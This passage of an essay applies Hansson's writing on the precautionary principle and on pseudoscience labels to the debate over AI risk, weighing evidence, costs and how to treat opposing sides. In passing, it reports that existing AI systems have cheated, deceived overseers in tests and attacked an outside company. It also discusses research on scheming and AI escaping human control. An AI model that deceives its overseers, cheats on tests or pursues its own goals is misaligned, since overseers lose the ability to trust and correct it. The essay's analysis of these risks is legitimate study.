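Much of the dispute is about what governments should do. In *Är försiktighetsprincipen ovetenskaplig?* ("Is the precautionary principle unscientific?"), Hansson (2019) explains why risk proponents don't have to prove their conclusion before governments act, although people often assume they do.

Scientists accept a new claim only if the evidence is strong, and the burden of proof is on those who make it. This protects later research from errors. A government may have to decide before scientists have finished. It can then rely on a scientifically grounded suspicion, based on data that are not yet strong enough for a firm conclusion, or on a supposition with no scientific basis. Under the precautionary principle, as Hansson interprets it from international treaties and European law, governments should take account of such suspicions but not of such suppositions.

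If a substance harms people at high doses, we have grounds to suspect that low doses are harmful too, even before anyone has shown it. We also have grounds to suspect a substance that harms other mammals, since their biochemistry is much like ours. Or suppose there are strong signs, short of scientific proof, that a volcano will erupt within days. Most people would think it outrageous to wait for proof before evacuating the slopes.

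Hansson contrasts these cases with a parent who refuses the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine as a precaution against autism. Researchers have found no such effect in large data sets, and the claim originated in a fraudulent article. Nobody can prove that the vaccine will never cause autism in any child, but the same is true of merry-go-rounds and strawberries with ice cream. If mere supposition were enough to justify a precaution, we could justify banning anything.

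Hansson doesn't discuss AI in that article, but the evidence about AI is more like the animal evidence than the vaccine claims. Researchers have seen existing systems cheat, deceive overseers in tests and attack an outside company. These systems are much weaker than the ones risk proponents fear, just as mice differ from people. But if developers make future systems by similar methods, it is reasonable to suspect that those systems will have similar faults. This gives grounds for suspecting that AI systems will act against their makers' wishes, but not for believing every story about how the world might end.

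A precaution can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. Suppose a safety test costs $100 million and would halve the chance of an accident costing $1 trillion. The test is worth its price if the chance of the accident is above 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Someone who recommends the test has to argue that the chance is at least that high, not that the accident will happen. Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, similarly argues that weighing costs against benefits already justifies a high degree of caution with a transformative technology. He rejects rules that put nearly all the burden of proof on one side.

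A worldwide halt to advanced AI, which Yudkowsky and Soares want, would mean giving up far more than a test would, so it requires stronger evidence. Pointing out that extinction would be infinitely bad does not replace that evidence. Hansson (2004) shows why in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, a paper on nanotechnology. People can invent a "mere possibility argument" for or against almost anything, because nearly every action might lead to a disaster or prevent one.

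Such arguments are sometimes reasonable. If a visitor to an arms factory puts a new pistol to his head for fun, it makes sense to warn him that it might be loaded, even if there is no reason to think it is. Hansson proposes two tests for judging these arguments. The test of alternative effects is whether the same action might just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters as much. The test of alternative causes is whether the feared result might just as plausibly happen without the action.

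Hansson didn't apply these tests to AI, but they are useful there. The warning that AI might increase inequality does poorly on the second test, because almost any valuable new technology might. The warning that an AI system might pursue its own goals against us does well, because electricity and vaccines can't do that. The first test is harder for a proponent of a worldwide halt, because AI might also cure diseases or help prevent a pandemic. The same test counts against Andreessen, since the mere possibility that AI will save lives doesn't show that we should build it as fast as we can. Hansson noticed in 2004 that enthusiasts and critics of nanotechnology both played down the uncertainty in their own predictions while being well aware of it in the other side's.

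Some people reject precaution altogether and demand full proof of harm. In his 2019 article, Hansson traces their slogan, "sound science", to a group that the tobacco company Philip Morris set up in 1993 to cast doubt on the dangers of passive smoking. He adds that politicians seldom apply this standard consistently. The American administration keenest on "sound science" in environmental policy invaded Iraq in 2003 on very weak evidence that the country had weapons of mass destruction.

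Andreessen is inconsistent in a similar way. In his manifesto, he lists the precautionary principle among his enemies. But in his 2023 essay, he urges the United States to develop AI as fast as possible because China might otherwise dominate the world with it. That danger may be real, but he asks for drastic action without having proved it.

Biologists have shown that people can ask for precautions without holding a doctrine. In 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked other researchers to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They said that nobody yet knew enough to rule out an epidemic, without claiming that the experiments would cause one. After a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, researchers resumed most of the work with safeguards, and the feared disasters didn't happen. This doesn't show that the biologists were wrong to ask for a pause. They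 had treated the danger as a hypothesis, so they could change the rules when they learned more.

### What the labels license

Calling someone a denialist or a promoter of pseudoscience changes how other people feel entitled to treat them. Hansson advises climate scientists not to let denialists choose the topics, to refuse them equal time in debates, and to expose who pays them. According to KTH's *Interview about new forms of climate science denial* (2020), he also advises well-known people to stay away from conferences with an anti-scientific purpose, because their names would add to the event's status.

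It makes sense to refuse denialists equal time and to expose their funding where scientists have settled the question. Refuting a false statement takes much longer than making one, so a denialist with equal time has an unfair advantage. Exposing the tobacco industry's payments helped people understand why a few scientists kept disputing overwhelming evidence.

In a real scientific dispute, the same treatment would stop people from finding their mistakes. Many researchers who study scheming disliked Summerfield and colleagues' comparison of their work with the failed attempts to teach apes language. If they had called it denialism and refused to discuss it, they would have kept running experiments without proper controls. Instead, several of them accepted the criticism. Similarly, Thorstad and Soares both reviewed Carlsmith's report. If a risk proponent had excluded Thorstad as a denialist,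 or a critic had excluded Soares as a pseudoscientist, readers would have seen much more agreement than there was.

Information about funding is also less helpful when the question is open, because people on both sides have interests. Andreessen invests in AI, and Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for much of the research on AI safety. Readers should know both facts, but neither is evidence about whether training will produce machines with lasting goals. In the tobacco case, scientists already had independent evidence that the industry's claims were false, and the payments explained why people still made those claims. Without such evidence, people can use a list of donors to avoid answering an argument.

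The worst outcome would be for both sides to follow the advice at once. Each would refuse to appear with the other, risk proponents because they consider the critics denialists, and risk critics because they consider the proponents pseudoscientists. Each side would then hear only its own arguments, and whichever was right would have no way to convince the other. The public would have to choose between them by reputation or political loyalty.

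Journalists and conference organisers can avoid most of these problems by applying Hansson's advice to particular claims instead of people. A programme about whether AI systems cheat on tests doesn't need a guest who says they never do. A programme about whether AI will escape human control does need people who disagree, and the same person might be an excellent guest for it.
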